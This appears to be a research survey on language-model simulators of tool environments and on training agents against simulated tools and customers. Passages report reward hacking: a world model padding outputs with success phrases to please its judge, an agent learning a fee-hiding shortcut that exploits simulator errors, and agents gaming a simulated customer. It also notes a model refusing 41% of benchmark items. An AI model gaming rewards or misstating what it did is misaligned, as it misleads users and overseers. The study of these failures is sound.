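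All-or-nothing scoring also makes accuracy fall steeply as the number of changes per call grows, even without a threshold. In the larger set, GPT-5.4 was right for 65% of calls with a single change. If it had the same independent chance of getting each change right, it would be right for 42% of calls with two changes, 27% with three, 18% with four and 12% with five. It scored 37%, 23%, 13% and 6%, which is not much worse. Gemini's accuracy fell much faster. It was right for 81% of single changes, which would give 35% for five, but it scored 5%. Calls with more changes therefore seem to include harder changes, at least for some models.

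### A small model trained on state changes

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 recorded calls from systems outside the benchmark. It predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best large model. The lead is only 12 calls out of 400, or 7 if the large model is allowed to reason, but the small model is much cheaper to run.

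The improvement came from calls with one to four changes. With four changes, the small model was right 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the best large model. With five, it scored 2%, no better than most of the others, and with seven or more it scored 12%, compared with 28% for GLM-5.

Training didn't make the hidden errors easier to notice. With five changes, the small model predicted 94% of the replies correctly. At least 92% of its predictions therefore combined a correct reply with a wrong state.

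The mix of training data mattered too. A version trained only on calls that change data scored 47.5% on states, the highest score. But it got none of the replies right when a call failed or changed nothing, because it tended to write success messages. A planner couldn't use it to predict whether an airline would refuse a booking.

### When a wrong record changes the decision

If the scoring function reads only the predicted reply, two predictions with the same reply get the same score, whatever the rest of the database contains. In the flight example, the traveller wants a morning seat for less than $300, so the agent still chooses the right flight despite the wrong points and the missing log entry.

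The points matter if the traveller also wants to reach 1,500 for an upgrade. The real booking would bring the total to 1,780, but the world model predicts 1,490, so the agent might reject the flight and buy a more expensive one. With this goal, the scoring function depends on a record the reply doesn't mention.

Gupta and colleagues show how such a dependence can cause harm in business software. In one of their examples, an employee may hold only equipment that matches their security clearance. The agent assigns the employee two more devices, and both calls return success. But the first assignment gives the employee more than three devices, so a hidden rule lowers their clearance, and some of the equipment is no longer allowed. When agents saw only the tools' replies, they completed 22–38% of tasks in this system, but only 2–8% without breaking such a constraint. When they also saw a log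 of every database change, they completed 14–30% without breaking one.

A hidden error can also affect a later call. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. The command may return nothing, so a simulator can get the reply right without recording the deletion. If the agent then tries to open the file, the simulator may show its contents when the real system would return an error.

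*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measured how well models predict such later effects. The test uses six small programs, including a shopping cart and a reservation system. The model sees a program's code and earlier calls, along with one small change to the code or stored data. It then has to predict the replies to 40 later calls. In one example, the change makes the program reject a call it would have accepted. The next call still succeeds but returns a count of 3 instead of 4, because the rejected call never added to the total.

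Four models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, exactly predicted 54–62% of the affected replies when they could see the correct replies to recent calls. When they had to rely on their own earlier predictions, they got 25–33% right, and the first error typically came by the third call. Reasoning helped much more here than in EnvSimBench. On most of the scenarios, it raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy from 62.3% to 81.1% when the correct replies were visible, but only from 24.6% to 34.5% when the prompt left out the earlier replies.

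These results are another reason to execute one state-changing call at a time and plan the next from the real response. But the response may not mention every change, so the agent should also look up any record its next decision depends on. For example, if the traveller wants to pay for a bag with points, the agent should check the points balance after the booking and before ordering the bag.

A developer can test a world model the same way, by scoring only the records that matter to the task. For the original flight request, these are the seat, the date and the total charge. A model that predicts all three correctly but always omits the log entry would have a Config Match of 0 on every successful booking, yet would still be accurate enough for choosing the flight.

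## Qwen-AgentWorld: simulating an environment over many turns

EnvSimBench gives the model the complete stored data before each prediction. A world model that simulates an airline throughout a conversation doesn't have this data, so it must infer from earlier calls and responses which seats are free and which bookings still exist.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, one with 397 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Each simulates seven kinds of environment: tool calls through MCP, web search, a command-line terminal, programming tools, Android apps, websites and desktop software.

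### One booking over eight turns

Suppose the simulator plays the airline, nobody else is buying seats, and a cancellation costs $50.

| Turn | Call | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_flights` | 09:25, $290, 4 seats left |
| 2 | `book_flight`, 09:25 | Booking B1 confirmed, $290 charged |
| 3 | Look up the baggage rules | One bag included |
| 4 | Look up the airport bus | Every 20 minutes |
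| 5 | `search_flights` | 09:25, $290, 3 seats left |
| 6 | `cancel_booking`, B1 | Cancelled, $240 refunded |
| 7 | `cancel_booking`, B1 | Error, B1 is already cancelled |
| 8 | `search_flights` | 09:25, $290, 4 seats left |

In turn 5, the simulator has to account for a sale three turns earlier. The confirmation gave no new seat count, so a simulator that copies the latest number will still offer four seats. The simulator also has to repeat the $290 fare, although $275 would look just as plausible. Turns 6 and 7 contain the same call but need opposite responses.

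Mistakes also carry over to later turns. If the simulator wrongly writes "4 seats left" in turn 5 and then adds back the cancelled seat in turn 8, it reports five free seats, which is more than there were at the start.

### How Qwen-AgentWorld learns to respond

The model's input begins with a description of the environment. This explains the task and lists the available tools, and it can include examples, a starting state and special instructions, such as making a certain call fail. The calls and responses so far come next. If *c* is the description, *a* a call and *o* a response, the model predicts

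*ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀ … oₜ, a₀ … aₜ)*

There is no separate database. A developer could list the airline's flights and free seats in the starting state, but every later change exists only in the conversation.

The data include more than 10 million recorded interactions. The Qwen team ran agents on its own servers and virtual machines, cleaned up public logs, and reused agent runs from earlier model development. Training has three stages:

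1. **Continued pre-training.** The model learns to predict recorded responses, along with texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. When a tool merely repeats its input, only 5% of those tokens count towards the loss.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to reason in writing before it predicts a response. Another model wrote three attempts for each example, and a judge picked the best. This left 7,094 examples.
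3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model predicts one response from each of 92,308 recorded interactions. A language model judge scores the predictions, and programs check some of them for correctness.

During reinforcement learning, the model learned to raise its scores without improving its predictions by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its responses. The team reduced this with the program checks and stricter instructions for the judge. In a booking simulator, such a phrase could make a failed purchase look confirmed.

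Each training example uses the real earlier responses, so none of the three stages trains the model to recover from its own wrong predictions in a long simulation.

### AgentWorldBench and its scores

Zuo and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, from runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and four other models on established agent tasks. It has 2,170 test cases. In each one, the world model reads the real conversation up to some point and predicts the next response. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real response and gives it a score from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

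- **Format:** whether the response has the right structure, such as the tool's usual fields.
- **Factuality:** whether its contents are correct.
- **Consistency:** whether it agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- **Realism:** whether it behaves like the real system, for example in style and in the range of its values.
- **Quality:** whether it is complete without being too long.

The judge requires an exact match for anything the conversation determines, such as the contents of a file written earlier. It accepts any plausible timestamp, so a wrong clock time doesn't make a prediction fail as it does in EnvSimBench. The table gives the average score across the five dimensions, from 0 to 100. The base model is the model before world-model training.

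| Domain | Qwen-AgentWorld 397B | Its base model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | 68.2 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Programming tools | 68.5 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| Terminal | 57.7 | 55.3 | 53.7 |
| Search | 37.8 | 30.8 | 37.3 |
| Android | about 60 | about 55 | 60.0 |
| Websites | 51.0 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| Desktop software | 67.9 | 60.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 58.7 | 54.7 | 58.2 |

World-model training helped the large model in every domain except tool calls, the domain closest to booking a flight. The smaller model did improve on tool calls, from 57.9 to 64.8. Search was the hardest domain for every model tested, which is consistent with the invented product lists in WebShop.

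A response can average well across the five dimensions despite a serious mistake. For example, one that offers a sold-out seat could get full marks for everything but factuality and still average 4.2 out of 5. Factuality was also the weakest dimension. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's factuality score rose only from 2.03 to 2.26, while its consistency score rose from 2.81 to 3.10.

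Separate tests used programs to check specific abilities. In tool calls that depended on an earlier change, the large model was right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for its base model and 88% for GPT-5.4. World-model training may therefore have improved its memory for state without raising the judge's score. But the percentages suggest there were only about 50 test cases, so a ten-point difference is about five cases.

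### What agents gained from the simulation

The published experiments use Qwen-AgentWorld to train agents, and none has an agent try several calls on the simulator before executing one. In one experiment, an agent practised in 4,000 simulated workspaces for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on the Claw-Eval benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the Claw-Eval score rose by 1.3 points and the QwenClawBench score didn't improve.

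Practice with simulated MCP tools worked much better when the simulator received notes about the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, and instructions for each response. On the Tool Decathlon benchmark, the agent's success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after practice without this guidance but rose to 36.1% with it. On MCPMark, it rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without the guidance and to 33.8% with it. The instructions also told the simulator to return deliberate errors and incomplete results, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the notes on hidden state.

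Learning to predict responses also improved an agent's own actions, as it did for DyMo. After training only on prediction, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 62.3 to 71.3 on version 4 of BFCL and from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On Terminal-Bench runs where the model's reasoning included a prediction of what would happen next, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

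### GlobeBench: one wrong value is a failure

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a single wrong value fails the whole response. Its 1,632 items cover code, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and customer dialogue. Some reuse tools from BFCL or the businesses in τ²-Bench, and many run on small simulators that the team programmed.

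Each item gives the model a history and a final call, and tests one of 19 skills, such as enforcing a quota or keeping a stored value until something overwrites it. The team obtained the correct response by executing the call. A program compares the model's prediction with that response, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of fields. A language model judges the cases the program can't settle.

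The team tested 18 general-purpose models and two specialised world models: the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld and the Digital World Model from Patronus AI, which created the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for six of the models, and for all 20 together.

| Model | All items | Call changes nothing | Call also changes records it doesn't name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.6 | 76.4 | 34.3 |
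| Grok 4.6 | 28.1 | 63.4 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.3 | 54.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.3 | 57.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld 35B | 14.5 | 34.8 | 1.4 |
| Digital World Model | 5.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| All 20 models | 19.7 | 43.5 | 5.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have scored higher if it had answered every item. It refused 41% of them, nearly always because of a safety filter against cyberattacks, and refusals count as failures. Qwen-AgentWorld did worse than the median general-purpose model on 14 of the 19 skills. Saban and colleagues didn't test its base model, so the result doesn't show whether world-model training helped or hurt.

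The last column may overstate how hard side effects are to simulate. Nearly all of its items are long audits, where the response has dozens of fields and each one has to be right. GPT-5.5 failed one audit because it gave a balance of −95 instead of −94, which also put the total off by one. It got the other 88 fields right.

In the same audits, the models were right 42.3% of the time when the answer depended on something within the last 40 turns, and 11.4% when it depended on something earlier. But when Saban and colleagues compared items built by the same procedure, the gap disappeared. That comparison couldn't include the longest audits because they have no short counterparts. Forty turns of baggage questions may therefore have little effect on the accuracy of a simulator's seat count, though forty bookings and cancellations could reduce it.

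One business item shows how a model can make a mistake when a value changes many times. A request succeeds only if a resource has the right status, which depends on a number called its capability. The history sets or changes this number 49 times but never displays it. GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated 89 and allowed the request. Grok 4.6 calculated 262, derived the wrong status from it and refused the request.

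Across the 76 audits of this kind, 31% of Grok's wrong capabilities were values the resource had held earlier, compared with about 7% expected by chance. A simulator makes the same mistake if it sells one of four seats and still offers four.

### Invented and missed refusals

Grok's refusal is an example of over-erroring, in which a simulator blocks a call that the real system would accept. Some of these refusals come from made-up rules, like the objections to valid latitudes in EnvSimBench, but here Grok applied a real rule to the wrong state. It did so at least once in 40 of the 76 audits, and 17 of the 20 models did so at least once.

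The opposite mistake, under-erroring, is to accept a call that the real system would refuse. In one GlobeBench game, the player had used up a crafting quota, so the game refused to make another item. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted success because it did not apply the limit, which had been set eleven turns earlier. Accepting the second cancellation in turn 7 would be the same kind of error.

Both errors were fairly rare across GlobeBench. The models predicted an error for 1.2% of the calls that succeeded and success for 6.6% of the calls that failed. The first figure leaves out refusals inside a larger response, such as Grok's, so the true rate of invented refusals is higher. Even at 1.2% per call, a simulation of 20 valid calls would have about a 22% chance of at least one invented refusal, if the errors were independent.

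Predicting that a call will fail is easier than predicting the right error. To pass any of the 112 items that test when a call should fail, a model had to predict the failure and report the right kind of error for the right object. Qwen-AgentWorld passed only 11, while the median general-purpose model passed about 61.

For an agent looking one call ahead, an invented refusal is usually worse than a missed one, because after a missed refusal the agent still sends the call and learns the real answer. Over several calls, a missed refusal can be just as harmful. Suppose a traveller has a seat on the 07:10 flight and wants to switch to the 09:25. The simulator predicts that the new booking will succeed, so the agent cancels the old one first. If the airline then refuses the new booking, the traveller has no seat.

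### How quickly predictions get worse

GlobeBench tests only one prediction at a time, always after a correct history. *WORLD AGENT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a model has to make one prediction after another. Its six test worlds are story scenarios in which characters act and other processes run in the background. A program computes what happens in each world and compares it with the model's predictions.

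The F1 score combines the share of predicted changes that are right with the share of real changes that the model predicted. A predicted change counts as right only if both the field and its new value match. The table gives averages for the start and end of a run.

| Information given to the model | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Brief descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
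| Brief descriptions, real changes shown after each action | 0.43 | 0.39 |

With feedback, accuracy hardly fell, even though the models had no explicit rules. The feedback corrected their picture of the world and let them infer some of the rules. When they had to predict the state 48 time units ahead in one step, they scored only about 0.15 on average.

### Trace2Env: a reference built from logs

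A simulator can also store the state outside the conversation. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long et al.) describes such a simulator, Trace2Env, for systems that are no longer available but have left logs. A language model first turns the logs into a reference called a worldbook. It lists the possible calls and state variables, along with examples of real responses and rules inferred from them. Each rule links to the log entries that support it.

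During a simulation, Trace2Env keeps a record of the current state and a history of the conversation. It handles each call in four steps:

1. The language model reads the call and the current state, and looks up similar cases in the worldbook.
2. A filter decides how far each case applies. Another customer's booking may show how a confirmation looks, but not that this customer has a booking.
3. The model proposes a response and a list of changes to the stored state.
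4. A program tries the changes on a copy of the state and saves them if they break no known rule.

The state record may be incomplete, so the simulator treats a missing entry as unknown. For example, booking B1 may exist even if the record has no entry for it.

Long and colleagues used the AgentWorldBench scoring method to test next-response predictions in seven environments. Of these, the simulated shop and benefits portal are the closest to booking and ordering. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

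| Version | Average of all seven | Shop | Benefits portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 69.5 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
| With five similar log entries | 73.8 | 86.1 | 96.1 |
| With the worldbook in the prompt | 74.4 | 85.9 | 97.7 |
| With stored state, no worldbook | 70.8 | 77.6 | 87.9 |
| Full Trace2Env | 75.9 | 85.4 | 98.1 |

Most of the gain came from the logs. In the shop, retrieving five similar log entries worked slightly better than the full system, and the team had only three recorded shopping sessions to build from. In the terminal environment, real examples helped more than inferred rules, which were useful only when the examples were also included.

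Stored state added little, but it had little chance to help in this test because each prediction follows a correct history, with no earlier mistakes for stored state to prevent.

### When the simulated plan meets the real system

The difference was much larger over many turns. As in the WebShop study, Long and colleagues had an agent choose actions in simulated versions of ALFWorld and SciWorld, then replayed those actions in the real environments.

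| Environment and simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in simulation | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, conversation alone | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, conversation alone | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The simulator without a worldbook looked better when judged by its own simulated results because it accepted actions that the real game would reject. In one task, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't support. The simulator reported success, and its later responses treated the box as placed. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would change, and the agent then found the right command, "move".

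This is strong evidence that records and stored state together can prevent missed refusals. The replay test doesn't separate their effects, because it compared only the full system with the simplest one. In ALFWorld, access to the list of valid commands may alone account for much of the improvement. SciWorld had only 40 tasks, so its gain is six more successful replays.

### What to store and what to predict

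Stored state keeps the simulator from losing track of a sale, but something still has to decide which changes to store. In another part of Chen and colleagues' study, a program kept the state of a story world and language models updated it through tool calls. The models often carried out events without the required causes, such as opening a gate before anyone had delivered the key card. They met 68% of these causal requirements when the types, objects and abilities already existed, and 36% when they had to create them all.

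Ordinary code can make those decisions when the rules are known. Saban and colleagues wrote a second program to apply the rules of the 76 audits that Grok struggled with, and it reproduced all 76 correct answers. GPT-6 Astra passed 56, and no other model passed more than three. Code had an advantage here because the rules were complete and explicit. An outside developer knows only some of an airline's rules, and code can't fill in the rest.

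A sensible simulator for the eight-turn booking would combine these methods. A small database would hold the fare, the free seats and the status of each booking, and code would subtract a seat after a sale and reject a second cancellation. Logs would supply the wording and fields of the responses. The language model would need to predict only the responses that neither the code nor the logs cover, such as the response to an unusual request to change a passenger's name.

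A wrong entry would stay in the database, so if the agent can also reach the real airline, it should update the stored fare and seat count after every real search or booking.

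## Training agents against simulated tools and simulated customers

Agents can also practise on a simulated airline. The agent makes its mistakes in the simulation, as in Sutton's Dyna, and a learning algorithm improves the agent's policy before the agent deals with any customer. A survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, divides practice environments into those that developers build from rules, usually as code, and those in which a neural network generates the responses. A neural network has the advantage that it can produce an endless variety of situations for practice.

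In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and Tencent describe TRUSTEE, which uses Qwen3-8B, a free model with 8 billion parameters, to generate the tasks, simulate the customer, answer the tool calls and assign the reward. Its only other input is a list of tool descriptions, and the tools don't have to work.

### One training episode

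Suppose the list includes the tools for searching, booking and cancelling flights. One round of training has four steps:

1. **Task.** The program picks up to ten tools. Qwen3-8B invents a customer, a goal, an opening message and the calls that the agent should need. The goal might be a morning seat for less than $300, and the opening message might only ask for help with a trip on Friday.
2. **Conversation.** The agent sees the message and the tool descriptions, but not the goal. When it writes to the customer, Qwen3-8B replies as the customer. When it calls a tool, Qwen3-8B checks the arguments and writes either an error message or a made-up result.
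3. **Reward.** At the end, Qwen3-8B reads the whole conversation along with the goal and the expected calls. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent met all the criteria, 0 if it met most of them and −1 otherwise.
4. **Update.** The agent attempts each task eight times, and a learning algorithm called GRPO makes the better attempts more likely.

GRPO judges each attempt against the others in its group:

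*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose five attempts earn 1, two earn 0 and one earns −1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The attempts that earned 1 get an advantage of about 0.7, those that earned 0 get −0.7, and the one that earned −1 gets −2.1, so training discourages that last attempt most strongly.

As in DyMo, the agent learns nothing from attempts that all earn the same reward, so TRUSTEE adjusts the difficulty of tasks during training. When the average reward in a batch rises above 0.5, the next tasks have more tools, vaguer customers or stricter criteria, and when it falls below 0, they become easier.

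In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was both the agent and the simulator. Tang and colleagues argue that a model can learn from a copy of itself because the copy is given the goal, and checking an attempt against a known goal is easier than making the attempt. Giving the simulator the goal may also make the practice too easy. The prompt for simulating tools includes the customer's goal, which a real airline's search doesn't have, so a simulated search may tend to return a flight that fits the budget.

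### Results after practice

The team tested the agents on version 4 of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark from the DyMo study, and on τ²-Bench, where the tools run on actual databases. These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After TRUSTEE |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn, written by the benchmark's team | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| BFCL, single-turn, contributed by users | 80.3 | 82.2 |
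| BFCL, multi-turn | 39.9 | 46.4 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 15.8 | 17.5 |

Every score rose, but only the multi-turn gain on BFCL is clearly too large to be due to chance. The gains on τ²-Bench amount to one more airline task, three more retail tasks and two more telecom tasks.

On BFCL, TRUSTEE still did slightly better than EnvScaler, which uses more capable commercial models to write practice environments as code. Training took 30 hours with TRUSTEE, compared with 170 with EnvScaler.

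Training with a more capable simulator did not consistently produce better agents. When Tang and colleagues replaced the Qwen3-8B simulator with a compressed version of Qwen3.5-397B, the agent's multi-turn score fell from 46.4% to 41.3%. A smaller agent, Qwen3-4B, improved from 35.6% to 37.9% with the same change. The researchers suggest that compressing the large model may have weakened it.

### When the simulated tools have state

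TRUSTEE's usual tools come from a collection of web services, such as weather and social media lookups, and the team treats them as stateless. To test stateful tools, the team took tool descriptions from EnvScaler and repeated the training with Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and could barely write a tool call. The table gives its success rates on BFCL in per cent.

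| BFCL category | Base model, untrained | Trained with stateless tools | Trained with stateful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, written by the team | 8.38 | 83.92 | 74.60 |
| Single-turn, contributed by users | 4.74 | 72.54 | 51.15 |
| Multi-turn | 0.00 | 7.88 | 1.00 |

Both kinds of practice greatly improved single calls, probably because the base model mainly needed to learn how to write a valid one. Multi-turn tasks remained very hard, with the stateless version solving 63 of 800 and the stateful version 8.

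Tang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the smaller gain. Stateful tools are harder to use because the agent has to keep track of what its earlier calls changed. There were also far fewer stateful tools, so the agent practised on a narrower range of tools and tasks.

The experiment changed both the kind and the number of tools, so it can't separate these explanations. Single-turn tasks don't depend on earlier calls, but the stateful version still scored 21 points lower on the user-contributed ones, which suggests that the number of tools matters. A third training run with an equally small set of stateless tools would show how much of the multi-turn difference comes from state.

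Another possibility is that the agent learned incorrect lessons about state from the simulator. TRUSTEE keeps no database, so the conversation is the only record that a seat has been sold, as in Qwen-AgentWorld. The team had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate 100 simulated conversations with stateful tools and 100 with the usual ones on a scale from 1 to 5. The tool responses scored 4.82 with stateful tools and 3.77 with the usual ones. These scores offer limited reassurance, because the judge had no real responses to compare with the simulated ones and could only rate how plausible and consistent they were. In EnvSimBench, plausible replies often came with a wrong database.

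The practice conversations also allowed at most three rounds of tool calls, which is enough to search, book and search again, but not to then cancel and check the result. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B and the usual tools, the model's multi-turn score fell from 46.4% to 44.3% when the team raised the limit to five rounds. The team attributes this to the limited reliability of both the agent and the simulator in long conversations.

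### Invented fares and invented rules

Tang and colleagues argue that a training simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. If a simulated weather service returns a made-up temperature for Seattle, the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the answer correctly.

The same applies to many details of a booking. An invented $240 flight would ruin a real traveller's plan, as it did in the MCP-Cosmos example, but it does no harm in training. The agent can still use it to learn to compare a fare with a limit, and it will see real fares when it works for a customer.

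Invented rules are more dangerous than invented values. If the simulated airline never adds a booking fee, the agent isn't trained to check for one. If it refunds every cancelled ticket in full, the agent may learn to book before checking with the customer. A simulator used for training can therefore invent values as long as its rules are correct, but an agent planning a particular purchase needs correct values too.

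### Simia and DreamGym

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a method from Microsoft and two universities that uses a commercial model as the simulator. First, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote complete customer service conversations, including the tool responses. Smaller models learned to imitate these conversations, then practised by reinforcement learning, with o4-mini answering their tool calls and deciding whether they had succeeded.

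Imitation accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On τ²-Bench's airline tasks, it raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 16.0% to 46.7%, and practice with simulated tools added only 2.3 points. The imitation data was built from about 5,000 example conversations from the same two businesses as the test, so the agent had effectively trained for the airline it was tested on. When Tang and colleagues ran the published model in their own set-up, it scored 38% on the airline tasks, above TRUSTEE's 26%, but only 2% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

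*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system from Meta that trains its world model on recorded interactions. Before predicting a page, the model looks up similar past cases and writes out reasoning about what the action would do. DreamGym also creates new tasks based on those where the agent succeeds about half the time.

On WebShop, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with GRPO succeeded 65.0% of the time after practising on 80,000 real steps. It reached 63.9% after practising only in the simulation, which itself depended on recorded shopping trips, and 75.0% after practising in the simulation and then on 5,000 real steps. With PPO, an older algorithm, the same combination reached 63.9%, no better than the 64.2% from real practice alone.

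### How an agent learns to exploit a simulator

A learning algorithm reinforces whatever earns a reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose an agent can handle the flight request in two ways. It can check the total with all fees before booking, which succeeds 80% of the time both in the simulation and with the real airline. Or it can book the lowest fare and tell the customer that the price includes everything. The simulated airline usually omits the fee, so this shortcut earns a reward 90% of the time in the simulation but works for only 40% of real customers.

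Training favours the shortcut, and as the agent switches to it, its success rate rises from 80% to 90% in simulation but falls from 80% to 40% with real customers. A developer who sees only the simulation results would conclude that the agent is improving.

An agent that plans with a faulty world model can make the same mistake as one trained in a faulty simulator, but it simulates again from the next real response. Training gives an agent many more chances to find an error in the simulator, and teaches it to keep acting on that error. One TRUSTEE run, for example, includes 25,600 practice conversations.

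*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes this problem with simulated customers. Its agents trained with a language model that played the customer, with either very little randomness in its replies or much more. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. *LOGIGEN* attributes these gains to habits such as phrasing questions in ways that reliably drew favourable replies from that model, and reports that the agent's true competence declined. Some randomness in the customer's replies makes such tricks less reliable, and testing with a different customer model can reveal them.

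### Correcting simulated rewards with a few real executions

A few real executions can show where the simulated rewards are wrong. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this while training research agents, which write and run machine learning experiments. They describe a predicted reward *r̂* as the real reward *r* plus two kinds of error:

*r̂ = r + b + ξ*

The bias *b* is the part of the error that stays the same each time the world model repeats a prediction, such as a fee it always omits. The noise *ξ* varies from one prediction to the next and averages out to zero. Training the agent for longer against the same world model can't remove the effect of the bias.

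The team therefore ran about 10% of the groups of attempts for real, in addition to predicting their rewards. They used the results to make two corrections.

The first method adjusts the predicted rewards. Using the attempts that have both a predicted reward *r̂* and a real reward *r*, a program finds the function *f* that minimises the sum of *(f(r̂) − r)²* without ever giving a higher prediction a lower corrected reward. In the flight example, the shortcut has a predicted reward of 0.9 and a real average of 0.4, while the careful way has 0.8 for both. Because the shortcut's prediction is higher, the function can't rank it below the careful way. If the two are equally common, the best fit gives both 0.6. The simulated attempts then reward both equally instead of favouring the shortcut.

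The attempts with real rewards do favour care, by 0.8 to 0.4. The second correction gives these groups more influence on the agent's training. Each simulated group has a weight of 1 and each real group has a weight of

*ρ = 1 + η² ÷ η₀²*

where *η²* is the current average squared gap between corrected and real rewards, and *η₀²* is the same gap at the end of a warm-up period. If the gap has doubled since then, each real group counts three times as much as a simulated one. The real tenth of the groups then has a quarter of the total weight. If the predictions become useless, the real results come to dominate.

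Training agents on a simple mix of real and predicted rewards gave worse results than training on real rewards alone, but adding both corrections to the mix gave better results.

For a booking agent, the real executions would have to run on a test copy of the airline's system, and that copy has to include the rules the simulator gets wrong. If the test copy omits the booking fee as the simulator does, the rewards from the two will agree and the agent will keep using the shortcut.

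### People and simulated customers on the same tasks

The customer is also part of the agent's environment, because the agent's messages affect what the customer asks for next. TRUSTEE and Simia both trained agents on customer messages written by a language model. Their τ²-Bench tests also used a model, GPT-4.1, as the customer, so neither result shows how the agents would do with people.

Seshadri and colleagues compared people with simulated customers on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer five times per task, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, each on four of the tasks. GPT-4o remained the agent, and τ-bench's usual program graded the results.

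The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with people in the United States. The difference was much larger on some tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

The gap on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the team chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks at the bottom level were probably easier than they looked. The selection effect explains less of the gap at the 60% level, where good and bad luck in the five runs should roughly balance.

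The results also depended on who the customer was. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the success rates with people and with simulated customers across the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Age | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
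| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Overall, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, although one of the dialect groups in that age range had only 22 participants. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. The differences between countries were small enough to be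 due to chance.

### How the conversations differed

Conversations with people and with simulated customers were about equally long, but the simulated customers were much more polite. Words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of their messages and 19.9% of people's. They also asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people.

Seshadri and colleagues also found different causes of failure when they examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and the customer alone in 62.2%. People left things unclear, misunderstood the task or followed only part of their instructions. An agent that trains with simulated customers therefore gets less practice at handling confusion,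 which causes many of the failures with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar differences in a larger comparison of 31 simulated customers and 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers behaved more alike, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. The language models it examined as judges often gave higher ratings than people did.

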